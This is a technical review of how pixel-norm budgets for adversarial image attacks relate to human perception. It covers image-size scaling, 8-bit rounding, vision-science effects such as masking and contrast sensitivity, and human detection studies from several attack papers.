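Enlarging an image by a factor of k in each direction gives it k² times as many coordinates. If every coordinate still changes by the same amount as before, L1 rises by a factor of k² and L2 by a factor of k, while L∞ and PSNR do not change.

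Going from CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels to ImageNet's 224 by 224 makes k = 7. An ImageNet attack would therefore need an L2 budget of 3.5 to allow the same RMS change as 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L1 budget of 588 to allow the same mean change as 12. An L2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet allows slightly less RMS change than 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and even an L1 budget of 255 allows less than half the mean change that 12 does on CIFAR-10.

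The same arithmetic explains most of the increase in Tanay and Griffin's L2 budgets, from 4.6 for 28-by-28 digits to 31 for 200-by-200 digits. The two budgets are 0.164 and 0.155 when divided by √d.

Croce and colleagues faced this problem because ImageNet models accept images of different sizes. They kept L∞ at 4/255 for every model, reasoning that the limit applies to each coordinate separately. Under a fixed L2 budget, a model that takes 448-by-448-pixel images would face half the RMS change of one that takes 224-by-224-pixel images.

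An L1 or L2 budget set without regard to image size can allow much smaller pixel changes in large images than in small ones. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) used budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.03 in L∞ for CIFAR, and halved all three for ImageNet. It cites RobustBench for the halving, but RobustBench has only an L∞ budget for ImageNet, which is half its CIFAR one. An ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR image, so going from an L2 of 0.5 on CIFAR to 0.25 on ImageNet cuts the RMS change to a fourteenth, from 2.3 levels to 0.16, and raises PSNR to 63.8 dB.

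They then ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, on three ImageNet models trained to resist attacks. The L2 version lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the L∞ version by 24.6 to 32.1 points. But the L∞ budget of 0.015 allows an L2 distortion of up to 5.8, about 23 times the L2 budget. Tran and colleagues say that L2 attacks in general leave images visually identical to the originals but reduce accuracy too little. On ImageNet, their small L2 budget would largely account for both results, whatever the merits of the L2 norm.

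### Rounding to 8 bits

Attacks usually compute with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole levels. If the original is already in whole levels, saving the attacked image removes every change smaller than half a level and rounds the others. A norm measured before saving may therefore not match the perturbation in the saved file.

An L2 budget of 0.25 on ImageNet, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by 0.16 levels, so rounding to the nearest level removes the whole perturbation. An attacker restricted to whole levels could change at most 4,064 coordinates by one level each, or 2.7% of the total. The budget is even smaller than the typical error from rounding a picture with fractional values. That rounding moves each coordinate by up to half a level, typically about 0.29 levels RMS, which gives a PSNR of 58.9 dB.

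An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, which also limits how thinly an attacker can spread an L1 budget. Each nonzero change in a file is between 1/255 and 1, so L2² is between L1/255 and L1. The PSNR for a given L1 can therefore vary by at most 10·log₁₀(255) = 24.1 dB, whatever the image size. The whole-level limit hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where an L1 of 12 is 3,060 levels, nearly enough to change each of the 3,072 coordinates by one level. On ImageNet, an L1 of 20 is only 5,100 levels for 150,528 coordinates. The 77.5 dB in the table would require changing every coordinate by 0.03 levels, which an 8-bit file can't store. The highest PSNR possible in a file at that L1 is 62.8 dB.

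Rounding the budget has a smaller effect. RobustBench flagged six entries on its CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard for using 0.031, about 7.9 levels, instead of 8/255. An attacker who has to save the image in whole levels can then change a coordinate by at most seven levels, not eight. The same limit applies to Tran and colleagues' 0.03, which is 7.65 levels. Ozbulak and colleagues kept their attacked images in whole levels and reported the norms on the 0-to-1 scale, so their figures describe images that can be saved without further rounding.

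### What PSNR leaves out

PSNR corrects L2 for image size and puts it on a logarithmic scale. It uses no other information about the picture, so it misses everything that L2 misses. Tran and colleagues overlooked this when choosing measures of visual difference. They rejected RMS error and all the p-norms because each applies a single norm to the whole image, while their attack mixes several. They then reported PSNR alongside other measures, although PSNR is just −20·log₁₀ of the RMS change on a 0-to-1 scale.

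Because PSNR is logarithmic, averaging it over a set of images gives a different result from averaging L2 and converting that average to PSNR. For example, two CIFAR-10 images with L2 distortions of 0.25 and 1.0 have PSNRs of 46.9 and 34.9 dB, which average 40.9 dB. Their average L2 is 0.625, which converts to 39.0 dB. Averaging in decibels gives less weight to the more distorted image, so an attack can look milder in a paper that reports average PSNR than in one that reports average L2 for the same images.

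For a single image, rescaling the sum of squares cannot recover how the change was distributed across the pixels. On CIFAR-10, changing every coordinate by 2.3 levels gives a PSNR of 40.9 dB, and so does changing only one colour channel of one pixel by half its range.

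## What does human vision respond to that L1 and L2 ignore?

L1 and L2 depend only on the sizes of the changes. Moving the changes to different coordinates, or turning some increases into equal decreases, leaves both norms the same. The norms also don't depend on the original image, so a perturbation has the same norm on a clear sky as on gravel.

L1 and L2 ignore whether each pixel became brighter or darker, which can greatly affect how an image looks. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) demonstrated this with two altered versions of a photograph. They raised every pixel by 20 levels in the first, and raised or lowered each pixel by 20 at random in the second. The first is a brighter copy of the original and the second is covered in grain, but L1, L2 and every other Lp norm give them the same distortion.

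One experiment tested the effect of position by adding random noise to a photograph, then rearranging the pixels of the clean and noisy versions in the same way, sorted by the brightness of the clean one. The noise values were the same but in new places, and the rearranged picture looked much noisier. Another experiment used an error pattern that was fully correlated with one picture, so adding it to that picture only changed the contrast. Adding the same pattern to a different picture did far more visible damage.

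### Pictures with equal error

The best-known demonstrations vary the type of damage while holding the mean squared error (MSE) fixed, which also fixes L2 and PSNR. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) made five damaged versions of a photograph of a boat, all with an MSE of 210 squared levels, or a PSNR of 24.9 dB. Wang and Bovik later did the same with a portrait of Einstein, at an MSE of 306 to 313, or a PSNR of about 23 dB. The table gives each version's SSIM, a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures.

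| Damage | Boat, SSIM | Einstein, SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Contrast stretch | 0.917 | 0.928 |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 0.775 | 0.730 |
| Blur | 0.705 | 0.641 |
| JPEG compression | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 0.576 |

The brightened and contrast-stretched pictures look good, while the compressed and blurred ones look clearly degraded. The researchers devised SSIM themselves, so the pictures are stronger evidence than the SSIM scores, because any reader can inspect them.

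Conversely, a small movement of the whole picture can cause a large error with little visible loss of quality. Shifting the Einstein portrait slightly sideways gave an MSE of about 870, nearly three times that of the blurred portrait, and rotating it slightly gave 577 to 590. Wang and Bovik judged the loss of quality negligible. The error is large because when an edge moves by a pixel or two, the pixels along it change by the full difference between its two sides.

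Using L1 instead of L2 doesn't make the ranking match how the pictures look. In the boat picture, the brightness shift changes every pixel by about 14.5 levels. If the black and white specks each change a pixel by half the range, an MSE of 210 requires specks on only 1.3% of the pixels, and the mean absolute change is 1.6 levels. The speckled picture would have about one-ninth the L1 distortion of the brightened one, though it looks worse.

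These examples involve far larger changes than most attacks make. An RMS change of 14.5 levels is about six times what the usual L2 budget of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10. The examples show that L2 can rank visible damage wrongly, but not which small changes people can see. That depends on several properties of human vision.

### Fine and coarse patterns

Vision scientists measure sensitivity to detail with gratings, which are patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's contrast is how far its stripes depart from the average brightness, as a fraction of that average. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer can detect the grating. In ordinary light, thresholds are lowest for gratings with a few cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle, and they rise steeply for finer ones. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, and its curve against cycles per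 degree is called the contrast sensitivity function.

Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of spatial contrast*, fitted models containing such functions to thresholds for 43 patterns, each measured on 16 observers. Their models also allowed for the oblique effect, the fact that people see diagonal stripes less well than vertical or horizontal ones.

This example uses the display from *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008), on which an image of 256 by 256 pixels spanned 3.2 degrees, or 80 pixels per degree. Vertical stripes that alternate between +0.01 and −0.01 are added to a uniform grey-scale image in which every pixel is 0.5. The stripes are 8 pixels wide in the coarse version and 2 pixels wide in the fine version. The fine grating has the same columns as the coarse one in a different order, so every Lp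 norm is the same for both. Each has an L1 of 655, an L2 of 2.56 and a PSNR of 40 dB.

The coarse grating has 16 pixels per cycle and the fine one has 4, which makes 5 and 20 cycles per degree. Both have a contrast of 0.01/0.5 = 2%. If the observer's threshold is 0.5% for the coarse grating and 5% for the fine one, the coarse grating is at four times its threshold and easy to see, while the fine one is at 0.4 times its threshold and invisible. These thresholds are round numbers for illustration, but real thresholds do rise by roughly this much between these two frequencies.

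| | Coarse grating | Fine grating |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per degree | 5 | 20 |
| Threshold contrast (assumed) | 0.5% | 5% |
| L2 at threshold | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| PSNR at threshold | 52 dB | 32 dB |

An L2 limit low enough to hide the coarse grating from this observer would also rule out fine gratings that are just as hard to see but have up to ten times the L2.

### Texture and edges

Detail already in a picture makes added detail harder to see, an effect called masking. *Contrast masking in human vision* measured how the threshold for seeing one grating rises when another grating, the masker, is present. With strong maskers, the threshold rose roughly as the 0.6 power of the masker's contrast, so ten times the masking contrast meant about four times the threshold. Masking was strongest when the two gratings had the same spatial frequency. For large patterns, it fell to half its peak when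 the masker was three quarters of an octave coarser or one octave (a factor of two) finer, so texture of roughly 3 to 10 cycles per degree best hides a pattern of 5 cycles per degree. Very weak maskers made the other grating easier to detect.

Masking is also visible in Wang and Bovik's portrait, a photograph to which they added noise of equal strength everywhere. The noise looked severe on the face and other smooth areas but was hardly noticeable in patterned and textured ones. Masking also explains their result with the sorted pixels, because sorting turns a textured picture into a smooth one, with no texture to hide the noise.

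Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, also objects that norms treat all pixels alike. He argues that the pixels that form edges matter more than others. This is compatible with masking, which makes changes near a strong edge harder to see, because the two claims concern different changes. Light noise beside an edge is easy to miss, but erasing the edge alters the object's shape. Borji's paper is an opinion article with no measurements on this point. He also suggests that perturbations are easier to notice on sketches, which lack background texture. The same should hold for MNIST digits, since most of their area is plain background.

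### Brightness and colour

The smallest visible change in light is roughly a fixed fraction of the background light, a rule known as Weber's law. Bradley (2014) combined this rule with the blur of the eye's optics and contrast masking in a model that predicts how well people detect targets on plain, noisy and natural backgrounds. An ordinary screen's light output rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so adding one level to a pixel at 50 raises its light by about 4.4%, and adding one level to a pixel at 200 raises it by about 1.1%. The two changes contribute equally to L1 and L2, although the first is proportionally four times as large. The difference in visibility is smaller than this in practice, because Weber's law fails in dim light and reflections from the screen brighten its dark areas.

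L1 and L2 also give red, green and blue equal weight. On standard computer screens, green light contributes about 72% of the brightness of white, red 21% and blue 7%, so a given increase in green light adds about ten times as much brightness as the same increase in blue. The direction of each colour's change also affects what people see, but L1 and L2 ignore it. If all three colours of a pixel gain the same amount of light, a, its brightness rises by a. If red and blue gain a while green loses a, brightness falls by only 0.43a and most of the change is a shift in hue.

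*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs of people so that video generators can't easily animate them into fake footage. The method converts each photograph to CIELAB, a colour system with one channel for lightness and two for colour (green to red and blue to yellow), and changes only the colour channels, where the paper states that people notice changes less. But a second stage changes the coarsest patterns in the red, green and blue channels directly, so the finished image can still differ from the original in brightness. The method then limits how far each red, green or blue value can move, without distinguishing a change of hue from a change of brightness.

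### Where people look

Vision is sharpest at the point where the eyes are aimed. Foley, Varadharajan and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Gabor Patterns of Different Sizes, Shapes, Phases and Eccentricities*, measured the contrast needed to detect small striped patches of 4 cycles per degree at various distances from that point. This threshold rose by an average of 0.47 dB for each cycle of distance. At five degrees, or 20 cycles, the rise is 9.4 dB, which means a patch needs about three times the contrast to be detected.

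People looking at a portrait spend much of their time on the face, especially the eyes, so a change there is more likely to fall where vision is sharp than the same change in a corner of the background. Faces also have large areas of smooth skin, which provide little masking. Wang and Bovik attribute the severe noise on the face in their portrait to its smoothness, but the two effects can't be separated in that image.

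The viewer's task also affects judgments of quality. Wang and colleagues note that people score the same image differently when given different instructions, and that prior knowledge of its content can change their ratings. Someone comparing two versions of a photograph for flaws may inspect areas that a casual viewer doesn't look at.

### Viewing distance and screen

The number of cycles per degree depends on the screen and the viewer's distance from it, neither of which is used to calculate L1 or L2. In the worked example, if the viewer moves to a quarter of the distance, the fine grating drops from 20 cycles per degree to 5 and becomes easy to see. If the viewer moves to four times the distance instead, the coarse grating rises from 5 cycles per degree to 20 and disappears.

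Laboratories differ widely in how many pixels they show per degree of visual angle. VisionScience's *ModelFest Methods*, which describes how researchers collected the thresholds that Watson and Ahumada modelled, specifies 120. To and colleagues used 80, and Meese and Summers (2007), in *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold*, used 25 in their first experiment. The finest pattern a screen can show alternates from one pixel to the next. It would have 60 cycles per degree in the first set-up, close to the limit of human eyesight, and 40 in the second. In the third it would have 12.5, which people can see at modest contrast. A photograph 224 pixels wide would span 1.9, 2.8 and 9.0 degrees respectively.

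People can also generally detect lower contrasts and finer detail on a brighter screen. The ModelFest specification sets average brightness at 30 candelas per square metre, while To and colleagues used a mid-grey of 55. The same change to an image can therefore be visible on one screen but not on another, even though its L2 is the same.

### How local errors combine

Models of visible error take these effects into account before they add anything up. Wang and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The model converts pixel values to light, splits both images into patterns of different scale and orientation, and takes the differences. It then divides each difference by the threshold for that kind of pattern at that place, including masking. A result of 1 means a just-noticeable difference. Finally it combines the scaled errors eᵢ into one number with a power sum, called Minkowski pooling:

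E = (Σᵢ |eᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/m).

This has the same form as a p-norm, but the errors that go into it already reflect how visible each change is. The models that Wang and colleagues surveyed typically use an exponent m between 1 and 4.

The exponent determines how much the concentration of errors matters. Suppose one perturbation produces errors of (4, 0, 0, 0) at four places and another produces (2, 2, 2, 2). The sum of squares is 16 for both.

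| Exponent m | Concentrated, (4, 0, 0, 0) | Spread, (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Infinity (largest error only) | 4 | 2 |

Doubling a local error multiplies its contribution to the sum by 2ᵐ, which is 4 for m = 2 and 16 for m = 4. Four errors of 2 therefore contribute as much as one error of 4 when m = 2, but less when m is higher. In general, spreading a fixed sum of squares evenly over n places, instead of putting it all in one, multiplies E by n^(1/m − 1/2). With m = 4, concentrating it in a sixteenth as many places doubles E. If L1 is fixed instead, the factor is n^(1/m − 1), and the same change multiplies E by eight.

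Most experiments on detection have found exponents of 3 to 4. To et al. cite 4 for objects against natural backgrounds and about 3.5 for gratings. An exponent of 4 gives the "fourth-root rule", under which a pattern 16 times as large needs half the contrast to be visible, whereas L2 would predict a quarter. Baldwin and Meese found that the rule held at the centre of vision, around it and in the periphery, once they adjusted the patterns for each observer's local sensitivity.

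To and colleagues tested whether the same kind of sum applies to changes that people can see clearly. Observers rated how different two photographs looked, on a scale where a standard pair counted as 20. Some pairs differed in one respect, such as an object's colour or the amount of blur, and others combined two such differences. Across 704 combinations, an exponent of 2.84 best predicted the combined rating from the two separate ones, with a correlation of 0.96. With that exponent, two changes rated 20 each would together rate about 25.5. Simple addition would give 40, and an exponent of 2 would give 28.3. The larger of the two ratings alone predicted the combined rating nearly as well. These results are good evidence that different kinds of visible change add up weakly, but they don't establish how changes to individual pixels combine, because observers rated whole images.

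An exponent of 4 in the data doesn't mean that the brain computes fourth powers. One older explanation is that a larger pattern gives more detectors a chance to notice it. Meese and Summers argue instead that the visual system squares the contrast at each place and adds up the results, along with its own random noise. Over n places, the signal grows as n times contrast squared and the noise as √n. The contrast needed for a fixed ratio between them then falls as the fourth root of n. (Their own model uses a power of 2.4 rather than 2.)

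They tested this by keeping a grating's outline fixed and filling in patches where its stripes had faded out. The observer takes in noise from the whole area either way, so filling in the patches adds signal without adding noise. Doing so lowered the threshold by about 5 dB in the first experiment, where one of the researchers was the only observer, and they replicated the result with others. Power sums over the contrast in the two patterns predict a drop of 6.0 dB for an exponent of 1, 5.1 dB for 2 and 3.9 dB for 4, so L2 fits this result better than the fourth-root rule does. Concentrated changes therefore count for more than changes spread over a wider area, but they may not count for more than changes that fill gaps within the same area.

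### Patches and spread-out changes

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares three perturbations scaled to the same L2: one from projected gradient descent, one from the researchers' own attack and one from an attack that alters a patch of the image. The patch was the easiest to see. In further examples with almost equal L2, the Square attack, which changes square blocks, left more obvious colour shifts and marks than the researchers' method. These findings are the researchers' own judgements of a few images, not results from a test with observers.

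The result is consistent with an exponent above 2, but the attacks differ in more than how concentrated their distortion is. People are more sensitive to coarse patterns, such as blocks of uniform colour, than to pixel-by-pixel noise, and a patch on a plain background has little texture to mask it.

Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing L2 with a normalised disturbance visibility index, which divides L2 by the number of changed coordinates and multiplies by 1,000. A higher value is supposed to mean a more visible change. On ImageNet, the index separates the Square attack (average L2 of 13.7, index 0.15) from their own attack (12.5 and 0.08). But it is misleading for very sparse changes. Altering a single coordinate by one level, which nobody would see, gives an L2 of 0.0039 and an index of 3.9, about 25 times the Square attack's average.

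The index also depends on image size. Zhang and colleagues' attack scores about 0.74 against one CIFAR-10 network and 0.08 against the same type of network on ImageNet, although the RMS changes are similar, at about 10 and 8 levels. Like L1 and L2, the index stays the same if the changed pixels move. A block of 400 altered pixels on a person's cheek gets the same score as those 400 changes scattered through the leaves in the background. Raising the exponent of a pixel norm from 2 to 4 would not separate these two cases. Models of human vision can separate them because they filter the image and account for masking before adding up the errors.

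## At what norm values do people notice a change?

If L1 or L2 measured visibility, people would start to notice every kind of change to a given photograph at the same norm value. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* by letting people strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. They also surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks. Of these, 27 used pixel norms, and each of the 27 had more than 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

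The experiment used three photographs that often appear in work on attacks, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each at 299 by 299 pixels (d = 268,203). The researchers prepared ten kinds of change for each photograph. In eight of them, a chosen set of coordinates moved towards mid-grey by the same number of levels, up if the value was below 128 and down otherwise. These sets were:

- a single red value, either in the centre pixel or in a random one (two kinds of change);
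- 288 coordinates, which were the red values of scattered pixels, the red values around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, or all three colours of a central block of 8 by 12 pixels (four kinds);
- 30,603 coordinates, making up a central square of 101 by 101 pixels;
- every coordinate in the picture.

The other two changes were noise patterns that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent produced to fool Inception V3, an image classifier from 2015.

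Each press of the right arrow key added one level to the chosen coordinates or, for attack noise, an L2 of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. Participants didn't know what kind of change to expect. They had to submit the picture as soon as it looked different from the original. They compared the two from memory but could return to the original with the left arrow key. They could give up if they still saw no difference after 128 levels.

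Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. To check that participants were paying attention, they included four extra trials in which the picture stayed the same for the first 19 steps and became very noisy at step 20. They excluded anyone who was off by more than two steps in any of these trials, which left 42 participants.

### Equally visible changes with different norms

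For the macaw, the median participant noticed noise from projected gradient descent at an L2 of 1,049 on the 0-to-255 scale (4.1 on the 0-to-1 scale), which is an RMS change of 2.0 levels and a PSNR of 42.0 dB. The median participant noticed a shift of every coordinate towards mid-grey only at an L2 of 4,402 (17.3), which is an RMS change of 8.5 levels and a PSNR of 29.5 dB. The two changes were equally hard to see at these thresholds, but their PSNRs differed by more than 12 dB. The shift mostly lowers the picture's contrast, whereas the noise adds grain. An L2 budget of 3.0 on the 0-to-1 scale for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph also allows an RMS change of 2.0 levels, almost exactly the macaw's threshold for the noise.

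The gap is much wider in L1. For the panda, the median threshold was 1,068,581 (4,190 on the 0-to-1 scale) for gradient-sign noise and 8,928 (35 on the 0-to-1 scale) for the 96 scattered pixels, a 120-fold difference. The L1 budget of 255 that Shirian and colleagues used on ImageNet lies between the two 0-to-1 thresholds, so it could allow either an invisible change or an obvious one.

The same two thresholds can be converted to other norms. If *k* coordinates each change by *a* levels, the *p*-norm is *a*·*k*^(1/*p*). For the scattered pixels, *k* = 288 and *a* = 31. The noise changed coordinates by an average of 1,068,581/268,203 = 3.98 levels. A later version of the study, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues), gives the largest change at this threshold as 4 levels, so nearly every coordinate must have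 changed by that amount. The table therefore assumes that the noise changed every coordinate equally.

| Norm (0-to-255 scale) | Scattered pixels | Gradient-sign noise | Noise divided by pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8,928 | 1,068,581 | 120 |
| L2 | 526 | 2,063 | 3.9 |
| 3-norm | 205 | 257 | 1.25 |
| 4-norm | 128 | 91 | 0.71 |
| L∞ | 31 | 4 | 0.13 |

The two thresholds would be equal at an exponent of about 3.3, which is within the range of 3 to 4 found in most detection experiments. L1 and L2 overstate how visible the noise is compared with the dots, and L∞ understates it.

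For L1, L2 and L∞, Sen and colleagues tested whether the thresholds for two kinds of change could come from the same distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares all the participants' answers rather than just the medians and can handle people who gave up. The L∞ comparison used the cat image, where the median participant noticed a change to the central 8-by-12 block at 35 levels and to the 101-by-101 square at 12. All three p-values were below 10⁻¹³, far below the significance threshold corrected for nine tests. They needed no test for L0, because people noticed changes to 288, 30,603 and 268,203 coordinates once the changes were strong enough.

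### Why no exponent fits every case

Sen and colleagues found two cases in which people noticed one perturbation sooner than another, even though both changed the same number of coordinates by the same amount. Such perturbations have the same norm whatever the exponent, so changing the exponent cannot account for the difference.

In the cat picture, the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values scattered over the picture when each value changed by 62 levels, but 37 levels were enough when the values were around the eyes. In the panda picture, the median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values and 31 levels when the 288 values were all three colours of 96 pixels. The p-values for these differences were 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the cat and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the panda.

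In a third result, people noticed a change to the central square of the panda image at a median strength of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole image only at a median of 9.5. If visibility followed any p-norm, they would have noticed the whole-image change at a lower strength, because changing more coordinates always raises the norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

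These tests reject the claim that one norm gives exactly the same threshold for every kind of change. With enough participants, almost any simple measure would fail such a test, so it also matters how much the thresholds differ. The eye and scattered-pixel thresholds differ by a factor of 1.7, which might be acceptable for a rough measure, but a factor of 120 in L1 is much harder to justify.

To find the best approximation, Sen and colleagues divided each threshold by the same norm of the original photograph and looked for the measure whose values varied least. The 3-norm did better than the other measures they tried, including structural similarity and distances inside a neural network, but its thresholds still varied considerably.

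The later version uses a simpler comparison, the highest median threshold divided by the lowest. A perfect measure would score 1.

| Photograph | L1 | L2 | 3-norm | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 73,853 | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14 |
| Macaw | 49,559 | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 46,460 | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14 |

(The paper prints the macaw's L1 ratio as 499,559, which appears to have an extra digit. The highest and lowest thresholds in L1 and L2 come from changing every coordinate and a single one, so the L1 ratio should be √d, or about 518, times the L2 ratio.)

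By this comparison, the 3-norm is best for the macaw and the cat, but L∞ is best for the panda. The ratios exclude participants who gave up, which happened in just over half of the trials with a single red value. Among participants who reported seeing that change on the panda, the median threshold was about 34.5 levels. Including those who gave up would raise the typical threshold above 128 levels, assuming the panda was similar to the other photographs. The 3-norm ratio between the whole-picture change and the single red value would then fall from 17.8 to below 5, while the overall L∞ ratio would rise above 30. The published medians therefore probably understate the 3-norm's advantage.

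Sen and colleagues also included the give-ups another way, by using the strength by which a quarter of all participants had noticed each change. The 3-norm ratios were then 20.3, 5.7 and 7.6 for the panda, macaw and cat, compared with 17.1, 21.6 and 24.2 for L∞. All these figures come from three photographs and ten kinds of change, so they support an exponent above 2 more strongly than an exponent of exactly 3.

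### Common budgets and measured thresholds

The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is too strict for the block change on the cat and too loose for the noise on the panda. On the cat, the classifier returned "lynx" once the central 8-by-12 block had changed by 20 levels, but the median participant noticed nothing until 35. An attack between those values fools the classifier and probably escapes notice, yet it is well outside the budget. On the panda, the median participant noticed gradient-sign noise at 4 levels, half of what the budget allows.

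Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, put the threshold for gradient-sign noise much higher, at about 15 levels. They based this on viewing a few hundred attacked ImageNet photographs themselves, and called it a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a uniform change of 15 levels has an L1 of about 8,850, an L2 of 22.8 and a PSNR of 24.6 dB.

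Perturbations from Szegedy and colleagues' original attack, which were concentrated on the object in the picture, became slightly visible in almost all cases when the mean absolute change exceeded 15 levels or the largest change exceeded 100. The threshold for the mean was the same as for gradient-sign noise, but the threshold for the largest change was nearly seven times as high.

Luo and colleagues' threshold for gradient-sign noise is nearly four times Sen and colleagues' threshold for the panda, but the two were defined differently. Luo and colleagues wanted a level at which the noise was visible in almost every image, including photographs where it is hardest to see. Sen and colleagues measured the level at which half the participants noticed it in one photograph. Their participants also watched the noise grow and could return to the original, which makes a faint pattern easier to spot.

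Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied attacks printed on ballots, where small ovals record the votes, in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*. Each image was a 40-by-50-pixel grey-scale picture of one oval, so d = 2,000. Six experts voted on which levels of each attack were "imperceivable", and the majority set the limits at 20 for L1, 2 for L2 and 16/255 for L∞.

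| Limit | Average change in levels | Largest possible L1 | Largest possible L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 20 | 2.6 (mean) | 20 | 4.5 |
| L2 2 | 11.4 (RMS) | 89 | 2 |
| L∞ 16/255 | 16 | 125 | 2.8 |

The L∞ limit allows about six times as much L1 distortion as the L1 limit does. This agrees with the panda results, in which people tolerated far more total change when it was spread out. The limits are coarse because Kamal and colleagues ran each attack at only six strengths, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between two adjacent strengths. A six-person majority vote also doesn't measure how often an ordinary voter would notice the marks.

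### Spotting an altered image without the original

People who see an altered photograph usually have no original to compare it with. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) therefore showed 330 people single images attacked at L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes and detected the larger ones somewhat more reliably. They had seen examples of attack noise beforehand, so people without that preparation would probably miss more.

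*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the attacked images as perturbed at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

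Zhao and colleagues take the first result to mean that 58% of the attacked images pass a human check. But the participants were also very reluctant to flag anything. They wrongly flagged only 2% of the clean images in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of image apart from how readily they call an image altered. Its measure is

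d′ = z(share of altered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged),

where z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q of the curve below it. If people flag both kinds equally often, d′ is 0. Here it is −0.20 − (−2.05) = 1.85 at 16/255 and −0.60 − (−1.48) = 0.88 at 8/255.

If the same people had to pick the altered picture from a pair, the theory predicts that they would be right in a fraction Φ(d′/√2) of trials, where Φ(t) is the area under the standard normal curve below t. That gives 90% at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates use average rates and assume that impressions of clean and altered images vary equally. Even so, they suggest that many of the "undetected" images looked slightly wrong to people who weren't sure enough to say so.

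In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They told participants that half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. This fixed the average selection rate at 50%, so the results rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice each one.

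| Attack | Mean change (levels) | RMS change (levels) | Share picked as perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 9.2 | 30% |

The paper labels the distortions as L1 and L2, but they must be averages per coordinate, because its L1 values are smaller than its L2 values. L1 and L2 correctly separate the two more visible attacks from the two less visible ones. But SSA-CWA has the largest distortion in both norms, and participants picked AnyAttack's images much more often than SSA-CWA's. The L∞ budget predicts none of these differences, because it was the same for all four attacks.

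*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) reports a larger mismatch. Eight participants saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM change pixels directly. DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and LTA alters the compressed code from which such a generator builds a picture. Each attack was built separately on three different networks, and the table gives the range of its average PSNR across them.

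| Images | PSNR (dB) | Judged modified |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 8.5% |
| DiffAttack | 22.6–23.3 | 43.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 25.8–26.0 | 80.8% |
| LTA | 18.8–22.3 | 81.0% |
| P2FA | 26.1–26.9 | 88.5% |

P2FA had the highest PSNR, yet participants spotted it most often. DiffAttack had about 1.5 times P2FA's L2 distortion, but participants spotted it less than half as often. LTA and GI-FGSM were equally easy to spot, although LTA's L2 distortion was at least 1.5 times as large. Shaar and colleagues describe the study as a directional signal because it is small, but the gap in detection between DiffAttack and P2FA is so wide that it is unlikely to be chance.

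The study also shows that finished images may exceed their stated L∞ budget. LTA has a nominal budget of 16/255, but it penalises larger changes instead of forbidding them. If no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels, the PSNR is at least 24.0 dB. LTA's average PSNRs are all below that, so its images must often have exceeded the budget.

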